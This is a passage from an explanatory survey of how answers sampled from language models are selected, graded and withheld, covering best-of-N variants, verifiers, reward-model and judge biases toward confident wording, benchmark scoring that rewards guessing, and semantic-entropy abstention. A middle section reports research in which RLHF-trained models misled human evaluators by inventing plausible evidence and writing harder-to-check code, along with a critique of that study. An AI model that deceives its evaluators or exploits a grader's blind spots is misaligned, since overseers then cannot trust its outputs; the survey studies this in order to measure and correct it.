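This is a worst-case bound, and the same paper proves that best-of-N loses about this much for some combinations of model and scorer. In an experiment on GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy improved and then declined as $N$ grew.

If answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ does about as well as any method could with the same scorer. The right $N$ is roughly $1/p$ times a logarithm, and the remaining loss is then of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$, ignoring logarithms. Hard questions thus need more samples and suffer more from the scorer's errors. With graded quality, even the best $N$ can fall short of the optimum, so Huang, Block and their co-authors propose another rule. It gives each answer the weight

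$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets how gentle the selection is and $\lambda$ makes the average weight 1. This limits how much weight an answer can gain from an extreme score, however many samples the user draws, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats a random sample. If the scorer orders typical pairs correctly, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by this measure. They also note that in the 2025 experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated rule or needed fewer samples. They agree that best-of-N with a large $N$ still exploits the scorer's errors.

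Tuning is difficult because $p$ and $\varepsilon$ vary between questions and the user knows neither. Iyengar estimates their distributions from a small labelled pilot, usually with 8 to 64 samples per task, and uses the success formula to choose a plan. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

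### Voting among the winners

Best-of-N can give different answers on different runs, even when $N$ is large. On one mathematics question, Qwen2.5-3B was right in 30% of samples, and best-of-N was right less than 80% of the time however many samples it used. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) proposes running best-of-N many times and taking the most common result, provided that best-of-N is more likely to select the correct answer than any other.

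Fresh samples for every run would be expensive, so they reuse the same ones:

1. Draw $N$ samples and score them.
2. Pick $m$ of them at random, with replacement, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most frequent final answer.

The method is in effect a vote in which each sample's weight depends on its rank. The group size $m$ has to be well below $N$. If $m = N$, the top-scoring sample appears in 63% of the groups and wins all of those, so the method reduces to best-of-N. With $N = 128$ and $m = 11$, the top sample wins only about 8% of the groups, so several good samples that agree can outvote it.

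The researchers tested three language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with two reward models on five benchmarks. The new method beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B with one of the reward models at $N = 128$, with standard errors of about one percentage point.

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by score | Majority of the bests |
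|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

On MATH500, best-of-N did worse than a plain majority vote in five of the six combinations of model and reward model. The reward models' scores evidently contained useful information that best-of-N lost by using only the top score. There was no gain on CommonsenseQA, the test that depends least on calculation. Like any vote, the method also fails when a false answer is most likely to win.

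### Good on average, poor within one prompt

People often check a scorer by correlating its scores with reference ratings over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference ratings came with the data and measured general quality.

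| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation among responses to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Best response chosen (chance is 25%) | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over a random choice | 21.0% |

Most of the variation in both sets of ratings was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference). Much of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between prompts, which don't help in selecting among responses to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

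Showing the judge two responses side by side worked much better than scoring them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. When the separate scores tied but the reference ranked one response higher, the direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect differences that its separate scores missed. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, and stricter tests with four responses did not always show a gain.

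The gap between a scorer's performance across all prompts and within a single prompt is sometimes smaller. Iyengar found that a scorer of code fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had an AUROC of 0.79 over all candidates and 0.75 among candidates for the same problem.

### Checking part of an answer

Sometimes a tool can check one claim in an answer even though nobody can verify the whole answer. For example, a medical answer might name the type of scan, the body part and a finding, and the type of scan is the easiest to confirm. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to choose among samples.

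The method lists the candidates' claims and notes which candidates assert or deny each one. The starting scores reflect how often each answer appears, so with no checks the method returns the majority answer. It then runs a limited number of checks, choosing those most likely to change the selected answer, and each result raises some candidates' scores and lowers others. In the ideal case, where 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes/no claims, six checks identify the right one, while testing whole candidates takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of success.

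The tests used four sets of questions about medical images. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 16 candidate answers per question, and a 235-billion-parameter model did many of the checks.

| Test | Coverage of 16 samples | Gain over majority vote, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 82.1% | +0.26 | −0.47 to +0.99 |
| PathVQA | 61.5% | +0.43 | +0.05 to +0.81 |
| PMC-VQA | 65.1% | +0.58 | +0.19 to +0.97 |
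| MedXpertQA-MM | 64.7% | +0.40 | −0.15 to +0.95 |

The gains are tiny and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers estimated how reliable each kind of check was on the same questions they used for the test. Weak checks are much of the reason the gains are so small. The larger model's checks of single claims scored 0.50 to 0.54, and its judgements of whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 means a check doesn't distinguish good candidates from bad ones. Selection was also limited because some questions had no correct candidate to choose. This was true of 706 of the 1,333 MedXpertQA-MM questions that the majority vote got wrong.

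### Programs, retrieval and learned verifiers

Programs can be very strict verifiers when the question defines what counts as correct. A proof checker passes no false proofs of the statement it is given. Ordinary tests are weaker because, as *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out, they can refute an answer by finding a counterexample but can't prove it correct. Simple programs can also be lenient. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 83% of incorrect mathematics answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter rule for reading the number cut it to zero on the 120 incorrect answers tested.

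A program cannot verify the answers to most factual questions by computation alone. It can check a date's format or confirm that a person was alive in a given year, but it has to look up a record to find out whom someone married.

Retrieval can supply the record, but the search may miss it. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a system for checking real-world claims. Its best search strategy, which fetched ten whole documents, scored 0.52 for recall of the needed evidence, while fetching ten single sentences scored 0.37. A verifier that passes only answers with retrieved support would therefore reject many correct ones. Drawing more samples makes up for random rejections but not for these, because if the search misses the relevant document, the verifier will reject the true answer every time it appears. The user then has to find better sources or accept an abstention.

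Learned verifiers need no documents, but their success depends heavily on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Answers are easy to check from the puzzle alone. With 32 samples per puzzle, and counting only puzzles that had both correct and incorrect samples, the verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% with majority vote to 3.1%. The probe on TriviaQA and SimpleQA also chose from 32 samples, but did no better than a vote.

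Expert-level science questions fall in between. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, had open-weight models break each answer to a GPQA question into steps and check them one by one. The system accepted an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 56.3% of the initial answers to all the questions. Checking a question used about as many output tokens as eight ordinary samples. When a vote over eight samples was also limited to answering 35% of the questions, 82.9% of its answers were correct. The 4.8-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −8.2 to +18.5).

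A strong learned verifier may also be able to solve the question itself, as GPT-OSS-120B could with the altered problems in Agrawal and colleagues' test. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two abilities for questions about videos by testing whether a verifier does better when it sees the candidate answers. Of the five verifiers tested, the weakest gained the most, although the order of the options also influenced weak verifiers. Some gains came from selection, including a 7.9-point gain over majority vote on one benchmark.

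## Graders that prefer confident false answers

A verifier can pass a false answer by mistake. A grader can also prefer a false answer because of how it reads, since graders rate quality and truth is only one part of quality. Returning the highest-rated sample reweights the samples toward whatever raises the rating. If the grader gives more credit for a confident tone than for a true statement, this method will tend to return confident falsehoods.

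### Points for truth and points for tone

Suppose the model in the goldfish example sometimes hedges, and two graders score its answers. Grader A gives an answer three points for being true and two for being unhedged. Grader B gives two points for being true and three for being unhedged.

| Sample | Probability | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Months" | 2% | 5 | 5 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think months" | 28% | 3 | 2 |
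| "Three seconds" | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| "Three seconds" or "a day", with a hedge | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Both graders rank the plain answer "months" first and the hedged false answers last. They differ only in whether they rank a hedged true answer above a plain false one. The next table shows how often best-of-N returns a true answer.

| Samples drawn | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
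| 4 | 76% | 18% |
| 8 | 94% | 16% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 64 | 100% | 73% |

With grader B, best-of-N returns a true answer if the samples include a plain "months", or if every sample is hedged and at least one of them is true. The probability is

$$(1-0.98^N) + (0.58^N - 0.30^N).$$

The second part falls close to zero within a few samples, because an unhedged "three seconds" almost always appears. The first part grows slowly, because the rare unhedged "months" is more likely to appear as the number of samples increases. If the model always hedged when it answered "months", the chance of a true answer would drop below 2% at eight samples and would not rise again.

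Weaker selection does less damage. Using grader B's points directly as weights raises the chance of a true answer from 30% to 35%, because the hedged false answers get no weight.

A grader's preference for confident answers can even help if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong. Sadi and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind across questions. The preference does harm when the grader penalises hedges more than their link to error justifies, so that an unhedged false answer outranks a hedged true one.

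### How people rate hedged answers

Developers train reward models on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of such pairs for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". These expressions appeared in 4.47% of the preferred responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones.

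The data show that annotators were biased against hedges but did not favour emphatic certainty. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred responses and 2.95% of rejected ones, and plain responses did slightly better than emphatic ones. The differences are small, and the comparison does not control for content, so some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse answers.

People evidently take a plain statement as a confident one, which helps explain why emphasis gained nothing. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it began plainly or with an expression of certainty, and about 10% of the time when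 it began with a hedge.

Relying on wording this way works well when the wording is informative. In a version of the game with full answers and feedback, where confident answers were right and hedged ones wrong, participants chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first twenty questions. They relied on these answers 73% of the time and chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A group that instead saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered to 98% in the later rounds.

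### Training against human approval

Preference training can exploit the same weaknesses in a grader as selection does. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

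| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, training improved accuracy and the models misled evaluators far less often.

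*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to these results. Their examination of the code found that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

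Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward also rose. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas it had declined when they reproduced the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that training had also cut off about a third of the prompts.

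The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but better evidence about what happens when a grader cannot check the facts. A reward model that is never given the passage has almost no basis for rewarding truth, so it rewards arguments that sound convincing. The same problem arises when a user asks a judge to rate answers about a document without supplying it.

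### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the four preference datasets. They asked for a country's capital and had the model score replies that contained only opening words. Plain openings received an average reward of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. None of the replies named a capital, so the differences came from wording. Such fragments are unusual inputs, so the exact sizes of the differences are hard to apply to complete answers.

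In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took complete responses and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They used reward models to score two copies of the same response, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with a confidence of 0 to 3. The models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the researchers added low confidence to the better response and high confidence to the worse one, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than before.

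These results come from older models, but newer ones have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They used multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and for each question compared an unhedged wrong answer with a right answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The middle column averages the four test sets.

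| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Loss from hedging the right answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 |

In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, the plain wrong answer won more often than the hedged right one. Grader B behaves the same way in the goldfish example. Hedging reduced accuracy more for the four newer models than for the old one, although the old model's accuracy was lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

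A reasonable grader would also score a hedged wrong answer higher than a plain wrong one, since the hedge warns the reader. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. How much a reward model penalizes hedging can therefore depend on the kind of question.

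The test used the same rather heavy disclaimer for every question. A model's own samples would vary more in wording, and many would contain no hedge. If all the candidates for a question are equally plain, the bias doesn't affect selection.

### Language-model judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, from 2024, tested judges that were given a reference answer. The study took answers that GPT-4 and another system gave to trivia questions and real search queries, and added expressions of doubt or certainty without changing the content. The judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that two of the judges marked correct.

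| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |

The smaller judge accepted plain wrong answers more often than hedged right ones, even though it could compare both with the reference. The larger judge accepted right answers only three points less often when they were hedged. The more capable of the five judges tested were less sensitive to wording, but all of them, including GPT-4o, were affected by it. In a separate test, adding hedges to a stronger model's responses shifted over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's.

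Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on whether the content was correct. Zhou and colleagues found the bias when people chose the better of two responses, a task that lets them reward style. Asking a narrower question may therefore reduce the bias in people, but it did not reduce it in the small language-model judge.

Judges also respond to features other than confidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, then compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with majority votes of three people. The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of comparisons. The judges preferred the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

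Both kinds of grader also favoured vague responses more than people did. Vague responses here are those that make many general claims instead of a few specific ones, which is different from admitting doubt. General claims are harder to get wrong. For example, "Exercise supports health" is safer than a claim about how much exercise lowers blood pressure. Selecting with such a grader could therefore reduce false statements while making answers less informative, much as the cautious prompt did for GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA*.

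### When hedged wording wins

Some graders reward hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses to questions about images, rated by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Among pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%, the preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. Because the responses in each pair were similar in length, length could not explain much of the difference.

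Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on preferences from these ratings made the bias visible in its output. Across three tests, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges after training as before.

The pairs alone can't show that GPT-4V preferred hedged wording itself, because a description that reads "appears to be a dog" may come from a more careful response that is also more accurate. Liang and colleagues therefore edited 96 responses without changing their factual claims and gave both versions to Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. All three judges gave the edited versions slightly higher average scores. They also flagged fewer edited versions as containing invented details, but only by one to three responses out of 96.

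The edits added hedges, an opening phrase about the visual information in the image, and a closing sentence of filler. The higher scores could come from any of these changes or from the extra length. The test shows that style affects current judges' scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

The type of hedge may explain much of the conflict with the earlier results. Phrases such as "suggesting", "likely" and "appears to be" are normal in careful description and can make a response sound more analytical, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" is a disclaimer about the speaker. A grader could reward the first type and penalise the second. The tasks also differ, since a short factual question has one expected answer, while describing an image often requires inference.

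Graders therefore may not all prefer confidence. The evidence for this preference is strongest for reward models scoring answers with explicit disclaimers to short questions. The clearest tests of how judges treat hedging in text used models from 2024, and the newest judges may behave differently. A preference for hedges would also be a problem, because a grader could then rank a hedged false answer above a true answer stated plainly.

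### Correcting a grader

One remedy is to train a reward model on when to reward confidence. Leng and colleagues took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and made two versions of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then trained the reward model to give the higher reward to the high-confidence version of the preferred response and the low-confidence version of the rejected one.

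Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response and compares the result with a running average. If $\hat r$ is the score without the statement, $\bar r$ the running average and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

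Stating high confidence raises a response's score only when the rest of the response is above average. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points if the rest scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

Both methods generally reduced calibration error in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B compared with ordinary preference training, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On GSM8K, the first method cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither method checks whether a response is true, so if annotators or the reward model rate a convincing false answer above a true one, the correction will reward confidence in the false answer.

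Fein and colleagues instead removed hedging from what the reward model uses to compute its score. Much as Armstrong and colleagues did for correctness, they took the difference between the average hidden states for hedged and plain answers as a direction $v$ of length one. Before computing each reward, they subtracted the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

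The average loss from hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, hedged right answers beat unhedged wrong ones 72% of the time, up from 46%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on a wide range of tasks, stayed at 70.1%.

The correction cannot give a grader knowledge it lacks. The old OpenAssistant model improved from 40% to 49%, which is still no better than choosing at random. Removing a preference for confidence can also discard useful information. In a test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, the full correction raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Half the correction left that model's correlation unchanged, so the strength has to be tuned for each grader.

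Most of these tests compared prepared answers and did not select among a model's own samples. Fein and colleagues tested best-of-64 on GSM8K, but they corrected the grader for length, not for hedging. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Greatly reducing a grader's bias may therefore make the selected answers only slightly more truthful, especially if the samples differ little in the feature being corrected.

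A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models got right unaided and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models agreed with the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right.

Another approach is to add training examples that mark the exaggerated response as the worse one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that this reduced models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also reduced the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The method treats people's judgments as the standard, so it cannot correct a bias that people share.

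Liang and colleagues broke a model's hidden states into features, such as one that responds to zebras in both pictures and text. They replaced the judge's ratings with the share of features active in the response that are also active for the image. Preferred and rejected responses then contained nearly equal numbers of hedges, and training on the new preferences reduced invented details more than training on the judge's did. Besides correcting the judge's preference for confident wording, the new score checks part of the response against the image.

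### Benchmarks that reward guessing

A benchmark is also a grader, and developers use its scores to choose between models and training methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to guess because of this scoring. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they surveyed, nine scored answers this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

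Suppose a model has probability $c$ of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore has a higher expected score whenever $c$ is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $k$ points, as Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA. The expected score for answering is

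$$c - k(1-c),$$

which is positive when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$ and solve for $k$:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give the penalty for 75% as 2.

For example, imagine a model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it abstains when unsure, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore scores higher when only right answers count. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, guessing scores 40 on average, while abstaining still scores 60.

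The next table rescores the SimpleQA results given earlier, in points per 100 questions.

| Model (2024) | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | −14.5 | −171.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | −5.4 | −390.2 |

Without a penalty, o1-preview ranks first and Claude 3 Haiku last, but with a penalty of 9, Haiku ranks first and GPT-4o last. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat all four models at either penalty.

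These scores are a little unfair, because nobody told the models that wrong answers would lose points. Without a penalty, guessing is a sensible strategy. Kalai and colleagues therefore want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring and to state the threshold and penalty in each question. Adding specialised tests of false answers would leave the main rankings unchanged, so developers would still gain by training models to guess.

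Stating the threshold also makes models easier to compare. A hidden penalty favors cautious models if it is high and bold models if it is low. When the instructions state the threshold $t$, a model can adapt to it, and the best policy is to answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Evaluators can check whether a model adapts by running the test at several thresholds and seeing whether the error rate falls as $t$ rises.

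The same rule applies to selection. Suppose a model's samples include "I don't know" and its most likely answer has a 50% chance of being right. A scorer that maximises expected points under right-or-wrong scoring returns that answer. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, it is worth −1 point on average, so the scorer returns "I don't know".

The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks. The 2025 paper supports the link to benchmarks with an argument about incentives and a survey. Preference training could produce the same behaviour directly, since reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Kalai and colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

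A penalty also can't correct a model's mistaken confidence. A model that estimates a 95% chance of being right will answer when the threshold is 90%. If it is actually right 60% of the time, it loses three points per question on average and would do better to abstain.

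## Withholding doubtful answers and training on selected ones

A model can state fewer falsehoods without learning anything by declining the questions it would probably get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 30 it is least certain about, and would have got 22 of those wrong, it gives 52 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 74%, but the user gets eight fewer right answers.

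| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Decline 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 60% |
| Decline the 30 least certain | 52 | 18 | 30 | 74% |
| Decline 30 that would be wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |

Accuracy on attempted questions is a poor measure by itself, because a model could reach 100% by answering only its easiest question. It helps to also compare the wrong answers removed with the right answers lost. Here the ratio is 2.75 to 1, which is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.36 points.

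Deciding when to decline takes a different ability from choosing among samples. For example, Kadavath and colleagues trained a judge whose only input is the question, so it can show which questions to skip but can't select an answer.

### Disagreement among samples

If a model gives a different answer each time, most of its answers must be false. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into the best-known signal for abstention:

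1. Draw ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c).$$

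When token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can be used to estimate $P(c)$, and this worked about as well. If ten answers to the goldfish question split five, three and two, the semantic entropy is 1.03. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Grouping prevents different wordings of the same answer from being counted as different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. They took a separate low-temperature sample as the model's answer and checked whether semantic entropy predicted when that answer was wrong. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state. The classifier did even worse when trained on a different set of questions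 from the one it was tested on, while semantic entropy needs no training.

The grouping step can go wrong. One model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, and the method counted these as different answers, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

*BEACON* (2026) reports a much weaker result for semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.595 on its own benchmark. A detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825. The 0.595 figure comes from the developers of a rival method, and their set-up may not have suited semantic entropy. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer should test semantic entropy on their own kind of question before relying on it.

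Longer answers need an extra step, because two sampled biographies may cover different parts of a life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy of these answers detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model directly. Once they rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, though, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

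### Errors that every sample repeats

A model that wrongly says a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a model that gives the correct answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and does not address misconceptions learned from training data.

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeated exactly the same text in all ten samples for about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions. The share would be higher if answers that differ only in wording were treated as the same. The paper's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that fewer errors are unanimous.

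*Semantic Energy* (2025) instead measures how often unanimous answers are wrong, and finds that in some datasets nearly half are. The two figures are compatible. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 hard questions wrong, and its samples are unanimous on 10 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it gets right. Only an eighth of its errors are unanimous, but half of its unanimous answers are false. Semantic entropy can therefore catch most errors on a test even when low entropy is a poor reason to trust a particular answer.

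In a long answer, one false statement can make the next one harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used web searches to check claims in long responses from four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later claims outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858.

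A likely reason is that the first false statement becomes part of the text the model is continuing. If a biography wrongly says someone went to university in Vienna, samples about their teachers will tend to agree on professors from Vienna. Chakrabarti's comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many of them a given threshold would miss.

### Checking related facts

If agreement across samples is weak evidence, one could also test what the model knows about related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed several other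 speakers agreeing on Palis.

They then wrote about eight related questions for each fact and combined the results into a score for neighbourhood consistency:

$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ is the same share for the $i$th related question. If a model always answers the main question correctly but answers four related questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, its score is 0.62.

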